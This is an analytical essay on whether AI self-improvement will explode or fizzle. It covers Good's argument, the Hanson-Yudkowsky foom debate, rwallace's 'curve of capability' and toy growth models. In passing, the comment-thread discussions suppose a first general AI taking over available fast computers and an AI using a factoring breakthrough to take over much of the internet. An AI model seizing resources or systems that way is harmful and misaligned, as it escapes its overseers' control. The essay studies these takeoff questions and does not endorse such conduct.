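# Rising Resource Costs, Antipredictions and Forecasts of an Intelligence Explosion

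## The question and the terms it needs

AI companies use their AI systems to help build the next ones, and forecasters disagree about how this will affect the pace of progress. Progress might speed up until people can no longer follow it, or the research might get harder as fast as the researchers get better, in which case the pace would change little.

People who know little about AI have to decide what to expect from it, and they tend to hear two opposing arguments. One is roughly that each better AI will take more resources to build than the last, so machines cannot improve themselves explosively. The other is roughly that nothing ties AI to a human pace, and that it will probably either stall or get far ahead of humans.

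The question is difficult partly because the two claims can both be true. The next AI may require twice as much research as the last one and still take less time to develop, if the researchers, by then machines themselves, have become more than twice as fast. The answer therefore depends heavily on quantities, and on the meaning of words such as "explosion" and "exponential", which people use loosely.

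### Explosion, self-improvement and takeoff

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He called a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdid even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

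That is nearly the whole argument. Most of the paper is about how brains recall things and store meaning, and it contains no estimate of how long one machine would need to design the next. Good only guessed at the cost. He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect at all, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

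The weak point in Good's argument is that a machine that can design a better machine need not do so any sooner than its own designers did, a possibility he passed over. A commenter called antigonus made this point precisely in the discussion under lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the future of AI. If f(x, y) is the difficulty, measured perhaps in years of work, that a designer of intelligence x faces in building an intelligence of level y, then Good's premise that cleverer designers are better designers means that f(x, y) falls as x rises and y stays fixed. An explosion also needs f(x, x+1) to fall as x rises, even though the target rises with the designer. In antigonus's example, an AI with an IQ of 180 may be much better than any human at building an AI with an IQ of 190, and may still take longer to do it than the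 humans took to build the 180. (IQ is only a label for levels here, as nobody knows how to measure it that far up.) Antigonus complained that writers on the subject treated the two claims as one "shockingly often".

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. In a fizzle, each round takes longer.

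Recursive self-improvement is a broader term for AI doing the research that produces better AI, whether or not progress speeds up as a result. Some of this is already happening. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its programming tool Claude Code. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's report of these figures made the phrase "recursive self-improvement" suddenly popular in 2026. The labs want to go further. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) cited a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. None of this settles whether an explosion is under way, because code is one ingredient of research, and a company can write far more of it without its next model arriving any earlier.

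Very fast economic growth is also not the same as an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, insisted on this distinction in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). His example was a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run copies of scanned human brains and owners can turn capital directly into skilled workers. In this model, the world economy doubles in size within months, yet nobody in it is smarter than the smartest living human.

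Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff is fast, the technical work of making AI safe has to be finished beforehand, without trial and error on slightly weaker systems. A slow takeoff gives warning, so researchers can test those weaker systems and governments can act, but many competing companies and states will then shape the result. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later round of this debate, concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should put more effort into the capacity to steer policy and less into getting every technical detail right in advance.

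### Three shapes of growth

Whether growth counts as an explosion depends on whether successive rounds get shorter, so it helps to look at how long each doubling takes. The table gives the year in which a quantity that starts at 1 reaches each level under three different rules.

| Level reached | Linear: adds 1 every year | Exponential: doubles every year | Faster than exponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
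|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 1.875 |
| 32 | 31 | 5 | 1.94 |

Under linear growth the doublings take 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 years, so growth measured in doublings slows down even though the quantity keeps rising. Under exponential growth the doubling time stays the same. In the last column the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the date never gets past year 2, however many doublings one adds. Taken literally, this means the quantity becomes infinite at year 2. In any real process, something runs out first and the rule stops holding.

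If each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the one before, rather than half as long, the doubling dates converge on year 10. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. For example, if the doublings take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the dates never converge, because the sum of those times has no upper limit.

In everyday speech "exponential" just means very fast. Strictly, it means that a quantity doubles at regular intervals, however long or short those are. World output, which now doubles about every 25 years, grows more or less exponentially, and so did the neutron level in the first nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky retells how Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite on December 2, 1942, until each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level then doubled every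 two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. By then it had risen about 16,000-fold, through fourteen doublings. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication factor, the growth would still have been exponential, but the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

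Yudkowsky used the reactor to sort opinions about AI. He replaced neutrons with improvements in AI and asked how much further improvement each one leads to. If it leads to less than one more like itself, the result is what he called an intelligence fizzle. If it leads to slightly more than one, the result is "combustion", a steady exponential growth like that of the world economy. If it leads to far more than one, and quickly, the result is an explosion. He warned that he was not arguing by analogy, and the comparison does fail for explosions. A bomb's neutrons have a very short doubling time, but it is constant as long as the multiplication factor is. An intelligence explosion as defined above requires the doubling time to shrink, since each new generation of AI researchers works faster than the last.

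Doubling times can also define a slow takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual change, predicted that world output will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports this prediction, along with his estimate of about a one in three chance that takeoff will be fast. On Christiano's path, the doubling time shrinks from 25 years to four and then to one, so even his "slow" takeoff is faster than exponential. He and Yudkowsky both expected acceleration, but disagreed about how much of it would come before the dramatic part.

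### Two kinds of returns

The shapes in the table describe growth over time, whereas the claim that better AI requires more resources is about how much improvement a given amount of money, computing power or labour produces. Two patterns come up repeatedly.

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the input adds a fixed amount, b, to the output, so output = a + b × log₂(input). With power-law returns, output = c × inputᵖ, so each doubling of the input multiplies the output by a fixed factor, 2ᵖ. When p is below 1, power-law returns also diminish, because doubling the input less than doubles the output.

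Logarithmic and power-law returns are easy to confuse at first, but they give very different results after many doublings. Suppose a project starts with an output of 10 and doubles its input ten times, to about a thousand times the original. If every doubling adds 1, the output ends at 20. If every doubling multiplies the output by 1.41 (a power law with p = ½), it ends at 320. The statement that "each doubling of resources brings the same improvement" fits both cases, because "the same improvement" might mean the same number of points or the same percentage, and a forecast can depend on which is meant.

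How returns translate into growth over time depends on how fast the input rises. If a lab's funders double its resources every year, logarithmic returns produce linear progress, a fixed step each year, while power-law returns produce exponential progress. The doubling time does not shrink in either case, which is the intuition behind the view that rising costs slow progress. But this calculation assumes that resources come from outside and grow at a steady rate. In recursive self-improvement, the output, better AI, is also part of the input.

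Yudkowsky gave a small calculation for the pessimistic case. An AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gets log(w) in return. It reinvests the gain and gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and logarithms to base 2, the successive results are 9.966, 9.980 and 9.980, so improvement stops almost immediately. The arithmetic is correct, but w is a single investment. An AI that kept working year after year would accumulate more work, and its progress would keep slowing without stopping.

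### The debates of 2008 and 2010

Hanson and Yudkowsky had their best-known argument about this in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson expected AI to change the world the way farming and industry had, through many inventions by many people over decades. Yudkowsky expected the step from roughly human-like to vastly superhuman AI to take between hours and a few years.

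Hanson opened on November 12 with an imaginary company, UberTool. It owns a set of tools that are good at improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He then offered Douglas Engelbart as a real case. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, led a skilled team on exactly that plan, and in 1968 showed the public its first computer mouse. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Yudkowsky thought the case lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output turns back into its input.

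These exchanges mixed two disagreements, one about how fast an intelligence explosion would be and the other about whether a single project could leave the rest of the world behind, as UberTool aims to do. The two questions are separate, because a whole industry of competing labs could go through an intelligence explosion together, with no lab far ahead of the others.

The second debate was shorter and much less famous. In 2010 a LessWrong user called rwallace, who was trying to build AI and had once believed in foom, posted an essay called "The Curve of Capability", arguing that foom will not happen because each further equal step in capability needs a doubling of resources. More than 250 comments followed. One commenter objected that the essay ignored what happens when better intelligence gets better at making intelligence, a point from Yudkowsky's side of the earlier debate. Yudkowsky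 then added further objections, including that the first general AI might find plenty of fast computers it could take over. His own case rested partly on what he called an antiprediction, a claim that sounds bold but only rules out a small part of the range of possible outcomes. Another commenter, XiXiDu, used the word more simply to mean the denial of somebody else's prediction. XiXiDu was less interested in who was right than in what a bystander could learn from the debate alone, and wrote that for such a person the prediction and its denial cancel out, so no conclusion follows.

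## The argument that each improvement needs twice the resources

rwallace opened his essay with two memory upgrades. In the late 1980s he added half a megabyte to his Amiga 500, and around 2010 he added 2,048 megabytes to a Dell PC. The later upgrade was about four thousand times larger, yet the two felt alike to him and did him about the same amount of good. His explanation was that each had doubled the machine's memory. He took this as one instance of his doubling rule, the curve of capability.

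### The examples

Most of the essay gives examples of areas where rwallace thought the rule held. Chess programs gain roughly the same number of Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, every time their computing power doubles. Go had looked like an exception, because the best Go programs of the 1990s relied on hand-coded knowledge and some of them played no better on a faster processor. Go programs also began to gain a steady amount per doubling once programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out many random continuations of a game and favors the moves that tend to win.

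In spaceflight, getting from Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuel rockets to Apollo, with its half a million workers, took repeated tenfold increases in energy and labour. In software, a second day of work makes a real difference to a program that took one day, but a program that took a year needs a second year, since one more day would make no noticeable difference. rwallace made the same observation about novels and textbooks, and about science, where he thought centuries of progress had taken exponentially more trained people and better tools. Evolution also seemed to fit the pattern, with hundreds of neurons in a small worm, thousands in insects, and millions and then billions in vertebrates.

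rwallace also addressed the atomic bomb, which looks like a counterexample because nuclear explosives hold about a million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. He compared deaths instead of energy. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 90,000 and 166,000 people, and the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed more than 100,000. The first atomic bombs also took 130,000 workers and $2 billion to develop, so the resources rose sharply along with the energy.

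The most relevant example for AI is chip design. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and according to rwallace, each generation takes twice the computing power of the last to design in a given time. The new machines supply that doubling, so the pace stays constant. This is a kind of recursive self-improvement, and it had gone on for decades without an explosion. rwallace concluded that a self-improving AI would manage steady exponential growth at best. But he gave no reason why the computing power needed for design must grow at the same rate as the computing power available. If it grew more slowly, the generations would come faster and faster.

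### Equal steps on which scale

Whether steps are equal depends on the units. One commenter pointed out that a sound with ten times the energy seems only a bit louder, so someone judging by loudness will underestimate the increase in energy. Judging a memory upgrade by how it feels understates the increase in memory in the same way.

The Elo rating is also logarithmic, as several commenters noted. A lead of d points gives the stronger player odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, with a draw counting as half a win. A 400-point lead makes a player a 10 to 1 favourite, and an 800-point lead makes them a 100 to 1 favourite. A constant gain in points is therefore already a constant percentage gain in the odds of winning.

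rwallace gave no numbers for his rule. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured something very close to it in five fields, including both of his games. They fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The table gives their results, with the gain per doubling worked out from the gain per tenfold increase.

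| Field | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold computing power | Gain per doubling | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 73 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 74 points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecast | 0.33°F less | 0.10°F less | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to true structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 2.0 points | 5 | 87% |
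| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that find oil | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

Thompson and colleagues concluded that linear gains require exponential growth in computing power, whereas economists usually assume a power law. This curve appears to have data behind it, but its shape depends on how capability is measured. A fixed gain in Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, about 1.5 for 73 points. The same 31 chess programs therefore show logarithmic returns in Elo points and power-law returns in odds, and nothing about chess settles which measure is right. Two of the other measures cannot go above 100 percent, so they could not keep doubling however good the programs became.

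The fitted lines also attribute gains from better software to computing power, because both improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues defended a causal reading by pointing out that engineers in these fields run experiments showing that more computing power helps. Those experiments establish that it helps, but not how much of the historical gain it accounts for. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, with a later program called Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations per second, while Deep Rybka was rated 3,202 and ran on 2.4 billion. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, Deep Blue would have needed roughly 600 times as much as Deep Rybka to play at that level. The two ratings come from different pools of opponents, so the figure is rough, but a large part of the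 smooth chess curve must be progress in software.

The choice between logarithmic and power-law returns came up in the comments. rwallace mentioned that every doubling in the number of items a factory makes cuts the cost by a fixed proportion, which another commenter remembered as 20 percent. A commenter called Perplexed replied that this was a power law, which gives a straight line on a log-log graph, where equal distances on both axes stand for equal multiples. The essay had seemed to describe logarithmic returns, which give a straight line when only the input axis is scaled this way. rwallace answered that he meant the log-log line, and that chip design was perhaps the clearest example, with repeated doublings of output for doublings of input.

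This answer weakens rwallace's case considerably. Self-improvement fades under logarithmic returns, but under a power law it may not. A power law is a straight line on a log-log graph, and the slope of that line determines whether progress that feeds on itself slows down, keeps its pace or accelerates. He inferred steady exponential growth from the straight line without ever giving a slope, although only one slope leads to that result.

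One commenter suspected that rwallace had noticed diminishing returns in a couple of places and then collected more cases that fitted. rwallace said that he used to believe in foom and had deliberately chosen fields with a reputation for fast progress. This gives some protection against bias, but his examples are still far from a representative sample. A list that Yudkowsky drew up in 2013 shows more varied patterns. Intel spent exponentially more on research, but its chips doubled in power faster than its spending doubled. The number of books that European authors wrote rose faster than exponentially after the invention of the printing press. Science as a whole may be making constant progress per year from exponentially growing investment. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all of these cases, and that nobody should pick a favourite from the list and declare that AI will behave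 the same way.

### Hard searches and Amdahl's law

When a commenter complained that the essay gave no reason for the rule, rwallace admitted that he had no mathematical model, but offered his best sketch of a two-part explanation.

One was the difficulty of searching for solutions. Many problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Testing one setting of a lock with a row of on-off switches takes a moment, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so a computer that is twice as fast can handle only one more switch. Similarly, in a chess example from Thompson and colleagues, a player has ten possible moves at every turn, so looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. rwallace traced the exponential shape of his curve to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that for some problems whose answers are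 quick to check, no method finds the answers quickly in every case.

The weak point of the argument is the phrase "in every case." A commenter called JoshuaZ passed on the observation that a self-improving AI might never need to solve the worst cases. It needs good circuit layouts and programs, which can be far easier to find than the perfect answer to the hardest possible problem. Chess programs themselves avoid examining many of the rapidly multiplying positions by judging which moves deserve a closer look.

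The other part was a general form of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s. Speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, five of which go on one task. A tool that does the task instantly brings the job down to 95 hours. If the job consists of twenty such tasks, halving the total time would take ten such tools. rwallace thought his curve held up so well in practice because even a spectacular breakthrough in one part of a larger job hardly changes the whole.

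An improvement speeds up a job much more when it applies to most of the work. If 90 hours of a 100-hour job go ten times faster, the job takes 19 hours, which is more than five times as fast. Amdahl's law strongly limits the gains from better tools, which usually help with one task, but it limits the gains from better researchers less, because they get faster at most tasks at once.

### When algorithms jump

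JoshuaZ's own objection was that better algorithms can achieve what no plausible amount of hardware could. His example was RSA-129, a 129-digit number. The inventors of the RSA cipher, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, published the number as a challenge in 1977, when factoring it was estimated to take 40 quadrillion years. The mathematician Carl Pomerance describes in *A Tale of Two Sieves* how quickly such estimates went out of date. In 1970 mathematicians could barely factor a hard 20-digit number. By 1980 they were routinely factoring 50-digit numbers, and by 1990 the record was 116 digits, thanks to Pomerance's own method, the quadratic sieve. In 1994 some 600 volunteers finished factoring RSA-129 with the same method, after running it on about 1,600 machines for six months.

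Faster computers explain little of this. The original estimate assumed a machine that could do one multiplication step every nanosecond. On the same imaginary machine, another factoring method from the 1980s would have needed about two months.

rwallace replied with Amdahl's law: a new algorithm may transform one task, but the task is usually a small part of what people are trying to achieve. Jordan, a commenter who worked in applied mathematics, said that his field was full of breakthroughs that had dealt with the major part of a problem. Then the pattern was fractal, rwallace answered, and for every problem like that there was a bigger one in which it made up only 5 percent. Another commenter called this moving the goalposts, which seems fair. If rwallace can enlarge the problem after every breakthrough, no breakthrough can count against him. He did name one that would, a practical method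 for solving all the problems covered by the P ≠ NP conjecture, but that sets the bar extremely high. A commenter called magfrump suggested a better version of the claim, in which a self-improving AI has to work through an ever-widening set of subgoals, and the slow ones hold it to the old exponential pace. That is at least a claim about real research, and measurements could show it to be wrong.

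JoshuaZ had imagined an AI that excelled at mathematics, found a practical way to factor large numbers and used it to take over much of the internet. Something close to the first half of this has now happened. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected, but they still brought forward their own systems' switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. The practical effects of one algorithm were much larger than rwallace's 5 percent suggests, though he could fairly say that a leap in codebreaking does not by itself make the next AI arrive any sooner.

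### The human exception

The human brain is the hardest case for the curve of capability, and rwallace raised it himself. He wrote that the brains of human ancestors had grown about threefold over the past five or six million years. Their "firmware" had also improved by an unknown amount, which he guessed was more like a percentage than a factor of ten. A threefold increase is about one and a half doublings, so his rule allows for only one or two improvements, yet a fairly obscure ape took over the world.

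rwallace's explanation was that a chimpanzee's abilities are uneven. In perception, movement and social reasoning, it was far ahead of anything engineers could build in 2010. Yet a chimpanzee trained in sign language was worse at parsing a sentence than the text adventure games of the 1980s, and could not do sums that are trivial with an abacus. It lacked one component, symbolic intelligence, and when evolution added that to an otherwise highly developed brain, ability leapt. AI could leap in the same way only if engineers neglected some key area for a long time and then added it. rwallace saw no such area, since people had worked on every path that looked even slightly promising. He added that engineers, unlike species, copy one another's inventions, so no small group would pull far ahead of the rest. That last argument bears only on whether one project can outrun the others, which is a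 separate question.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that chimpanzees were complete animals, well suited to their environment, and not lopsided. He argued that natural selection had produced an enormous jump in ability by adding a little complexity and about four times the computing power. He saw no evidence in the essay that this was the only such jump, "except the bare assertion itself", and suggested that an AI rewriting its own code might be another. rwallace replied that programs had been modifying their own code for decades. XiXiDu thought the further jump Yudkowsky suggested was equally unsupported, and doubted that the change from ape to human had been small, since the human genome contains 40 to 45 million bases that chimpanzees lack.

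Another commenter accepted the explanation but drew the opposite conclusion. He suggested that computers are in the lopsided state rwallace described, and that the first one to acquire general intelligence will have a huge advantage from the start. rwallace partly answered this by saying that computers already make up for people's poor memory and arithmetic, so any gap would have to be in people and computers taken together. Without that answer, I would give the objection more weight than Yudkowsky's. rwallace thought there was no big gap there, but agreed that he could not prove it. His own account of Go counts against him, because it shows that a gap can remain when it is hard to fill, even if people are working on it. Programmers had worked on Go for decades, but some of the best programs could not use extra processing power until a new method was found.

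Yudkowsky examined the evidence from brains at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argued that most of the human gain in intelligence probably came from better organisation rather than larger brains. If making the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, four times larger had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have done so much sooner, because organ size changes easily under selection. The better-organised brain did not need to be a hundred times larger, which counts against the claim that each gain in intelligence always takes exponentially more hardware.

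He then argued from energy. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, or extra brain tissue produced little extra thinking, evolution would favor a smaller brain that used less energy. But brains grew as they became more efficient, much as people may spend more on lighting once lamps become cheaper to run. So for most of that period, the benefits of larger brains must have outweighed the energy they used. The argument is good as far as it goes, but it doesn't show how much ability each doubling in brain size adds, and Yudkowsky admitted that a fourfold increase is very little evidence of this. The growth also seems to have stopped, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now.

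The pace of human evolution is some further evidence against the view that each improvement needs far more resources than the last. By Yudkowsky's figures, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took only another 1.8 million to evolve into *Homo sapiens*. The shorter interval may still have contained more optimisation, if selection for intelligence had become much stronger. Yudkowsky allowed for some increase in selection but thought that it was limited. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population, and one with a tenth of the benefit has a tenth of the chance. So if each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the last, evolution would have more or less stopped.

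Differences among living people suggest the same thing. Jordan noted that the most brilliant academics have brains about the same size as average people's, yet achieve things that no number of average people could. rwallace agreed that people with an IQ of 130 are much more effective than people with an IQ of 80, but saw a much smaller gap between 130 and 180. Carl Shulman replied with a study in which scientific performance and income kept improving with IQ well past 130.

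The best defence of rwallace's position is probably a point he made only in passing, when he agreed with Perplexed that language had mattered because it made people cleverer as a group. Once a species can talk, knowledge accumulates over generations, and a species can cross that threshold only once. Much of the gap between chimpanzee and human achievements may therefore come from accumulated knowledge and large populations, with individual brains contributing less than it seems. Yudkowsky took this argument seriously, but replied that humans might be barely over the threshold, since they cannot copy skills from one head to another as AIs could. He conceded that growth records alone could hardly settle the question. The human case is enough to show that the curve of capability is not a universal law, but a single case is a poor basis for estimating how likely another jump is.

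### The part of the loop that never improved

rwallace's strongest evidence was that chip design had fed on its own output for decades and had grown only exponentially. Commenters objected that the loop had never been closed. A process with several steps cannot go faster than its slowest step, and in chip design that step still seemed to involve human brains, which were no better than they had been a generation earlier.

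Amdahl's law also applies here, this time as an objection to rwallace's argument. If people do 30 hours of a 100-hour design job, faster computers can never bring it below 30 hours. That limit disappears if machines take over those 30 hours too and get faster with every generation. A commenter called soreff, who worked on chip-design software, reported that the software's running time was also a major bottleneck. But another commenter, saturn, argued that the process would stay tied to a human timescale as long as it needed any serious human reasoning, and that once it didn't, other bottlenecks would not necessarily appear in the right places to have the same effect.

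Yudkowsky made a similar point with a story about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart of computing power followed one steady trend past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him why the trend would not change once minds that powerful were doing the research. Kurzweil answered that those minds were what would keep it going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because the trend recorded how fast human engineers had overcome a series of difficulties, and faster engineers should overcome them sooner. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if its next generation of chips still took eighteen months. The old pace would continue only if chips became much harder to design just as AIs took over the work. Yudkowsky trusted the argument to show that progress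 would speed up, but not by how much.

rwallace replied that some bottleneck outside the improving part will always remain, if only because knowledge ultimately comes from feedback from the real world. The commenter JGWeissman thought that an AI could overtake humans long before it reached that limit, since people gather observations more slowly than physics allows and don't draw every conclusion they could from them. rwallace answered that the need for data would fall as computers and algorithms improved, but only as fast as the curve of capability allowed, which assumes what he had set out to show.

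How much the outside world slows research down varies by field, and Yudkowsky suggested judging this by whether equipment sits idle. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so faster thinkers would mostly wait longer to use them. Most laboratories, however, close at night so that their staff can sleep, which suggests that their work is limited by people. He accepted that instruments might become the limit once thinking became abundant, and that building better ones takes time. rwallace was surely right that there will always be a bottleneck, but his conclusion requires each new one to be about as restrictive as the human one was.

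### What would refute the claim

Perplexed asked how the world would look different if rwallace was wrong. Rwallace replied that people should then be able to get sustained, faster than exponential improvement wherever they could feed the output of an improvement process back into the process itself. His examples were programming tools, chip design and Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. If he was right, the best anyone could get from such a loop would be steady exponential growth. He said that all the evidence so far supported him and that he would very much like to see a counterexample.

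It was a real prediction, but the evidence he had in 2010 was weaker than he thought. All of those loops included people, and those who expected an explosion also expected such loops to run at a steady pace. Only a loop that could run without people would show which view was right.

Such a loop might be hard to recognize early. If each doubling of an AI's abilities takes 90 percent as long as the last, the first three might take 12, 10.8 and 9.7 months. Observers could attribute the decrease of just over two months to noise or a good year for funding. Yet if the pattern continued, the rest of the explosion would happen within the next seven and a half years. A single jump would not count as sustained growth, even if it were as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. A commenter called wedrifid joked that believers in foom would be dead, along with everyone else, by the time the evidence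 was in.

The two sides would also have to agree in advance on which loop counts as a test. rwallace predicted that when computer chips began inventing their own design techniques, he would cite this as another example of the curve of capability, and his opponents would say that the real test was still one stage away.

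## When rising costs stop an explosion and when they do not

Self-improvement slows down as advances require more research effort, and speeds up as researchers get faster. A small model shows which effect is stronger. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that each generation of their work makes research h times faster but needs g times as much research effort as the generation before. Here h is the speed factor and g is the cost factor. In all the examples, h is 2, so a generation is a doubling of research speed.

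If the first generation takes a year, the second needs g years of work at the original speed. The new researchers are h times as fast, so they finish it in g/h years. The third generation takes (g/h)² years. If we number the first generation 0 and call the time it takes t₀, generation n takes t₀ × (g/h)ⁿ.

Rising costs (g above 1) are compatible with every outcome. If g is smaller than h, each generation takes less time than the last, which is an intelligence explosion. If g equals h, every generation takes the same time and growth is exponential. If g is larger than h, each generation takes longer than the last, which is a fizzle.

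The table covers ten generations, the first of which takes 12 months. In all three rows, research ends up 1,024 times as fast as at the start.

| Cost factor g | 2nd generation | 5th generation | 10th generation | All ten | Endless generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 months | 3.8 months | 0.9 months | 45 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | No limit |
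| 3 | 18 months | 5 years | 38 years | 113 years | No limit |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. In the top row, the tenth generation takes 38 times as much research as the first, yet the machines finish it in under a month. Each generation takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so even an endless series would take only 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months. The middle row represents rwallace's account of chip design, in which each generation needs twice the resources of the one before and supplies them.

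Even the fizzle in the bottom row involves a lot of self-improvement. At the original research speed, the same ten generations would have taken about 29,500 years.

When g is close to h, a small change in g can greatly change the outcome. Raising g from 1.9 to 2.1 increases the time for ten generations from 8 years to 12.6, and an endless series that would have taken 20 years never finishes. If the first generation takes ten years, the endless series in the top row takes forty, so an explosion in this sense could be slow by human standards for a long time.

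### One exponent instead of two factors

A single number, the returns exponent r, can replace g and h. It is the number of times research speed doubles for each doubling of the research done so far. After n generations, research speed has grown by a factor of hⁿ. Once a few generations have passed, the total research done grows by a factor of about g per generation, because the latest generations account for most of it. Speed has therefore doubled n × log₂ h times and total research about n × log₂ g times. Dividing one by the other gives

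r = ln h / ln g.

For g = 1.5, 2 and 3, r is 1.71, 1 and 0.63. So r is above 1 exactly when g is below h. (If costs do not rise at all, g is 1 and r is infinite.)

The same idea works without separate generations. Let R be cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far. If speed rises as the r-th power of R, then with suitable units

dR/dt = Rʳ.

Starting from R = 1, the solution depends on r:

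- For r below 1, R = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)), which is polynomial growth. With r = ½, for example, R grows roughly as the square of time.
- For r = 1, R = eᵗ, which is exponential growth.
- For r above 1, R = (1 − (r − 1)t)^(−1/(r − 1)), which reaches infinity at t = 1/(r − 1).

One unit of time here is how long it would take to repeat all the research so far at the starting speed. If that is five years, R becomes infinite after five years with r = 2 and after 50 years with r = 1.1.

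Aaron Roth, in *Takeoff speed: simple asymptotics in a toy model*, used the same equation to question the intelligence explosion. He modeled an AI's intelligence as a function f of cumulative research R, with research progressing at a rate equal to that intelligence. If f(R) = Rʳ for any r below 1, intelligence grows only polynomially. Roth concluded that the usual story of an explosion assumes that designing intelligence is one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely.

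A commenter replied that Roth's dividing line, at which twice the research gives twice the intelligence, is not an extreme case. In practice, the commenter wrote, a clever trick more often adds a percentage, such as 10 percent more efficiency, than the fixed amount Roth had pictured. If every trick takes the same effort, then g = 1 and growth is far faster than exponential. Roth accepted that multiplying gains make strong feedback more plausible. The exchange doesn't affect his mathematics, but it removes the reason to assume that r is below 1.

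### Logarithmic returns and straight lines

With purely logarithmic returns, an explosion is impossible. Suppose research speed starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every doubling of cumulative research, R. Speed reaches 2 when R is 2, 4 when R is 8, 8 when R is 128, and 16 when R is 32,768. After the first doubling of speed, each further doubling multiplies the required research by 4, then 16, then 256. No fixed speed factor can keep up with these growing requirements. When Roth ran his model with logarithmic returns for a million time steps, intelligence did not reach 17.

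If research speed is f(R), it changes at the rate f′(R) × dR/dt. Since dR/dt is the research speed, dividing by it shows that speed grows at the percentage rate f′(R), the slope of the curve at that point. The slope of a logarithmic curve falls as R rises, so each doubling of speed takes longer than the one before.

A power law is different, because its slope on ordinary axes can rise or fall. On a log-log graph it is a straight line with slope r, so the line rwallace had in mind rules out an explosion only if r is at most 1.

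He would also have needed a line showing the speed of AI research against cumulative research. Most of his examples compared something else, such as playing strength with computing power. Using research speed also avoids the problem of scale that chess ratings have, because we can count months to check whether the next AI takes half as long to develop.

### Three earlier versions of the question

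Philosophers and AI theorists had asked much the same question in other terms. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) rebuilt Good's argument around what he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every designer can build a system 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence is more than a hundred times its starting level after 49 steps.

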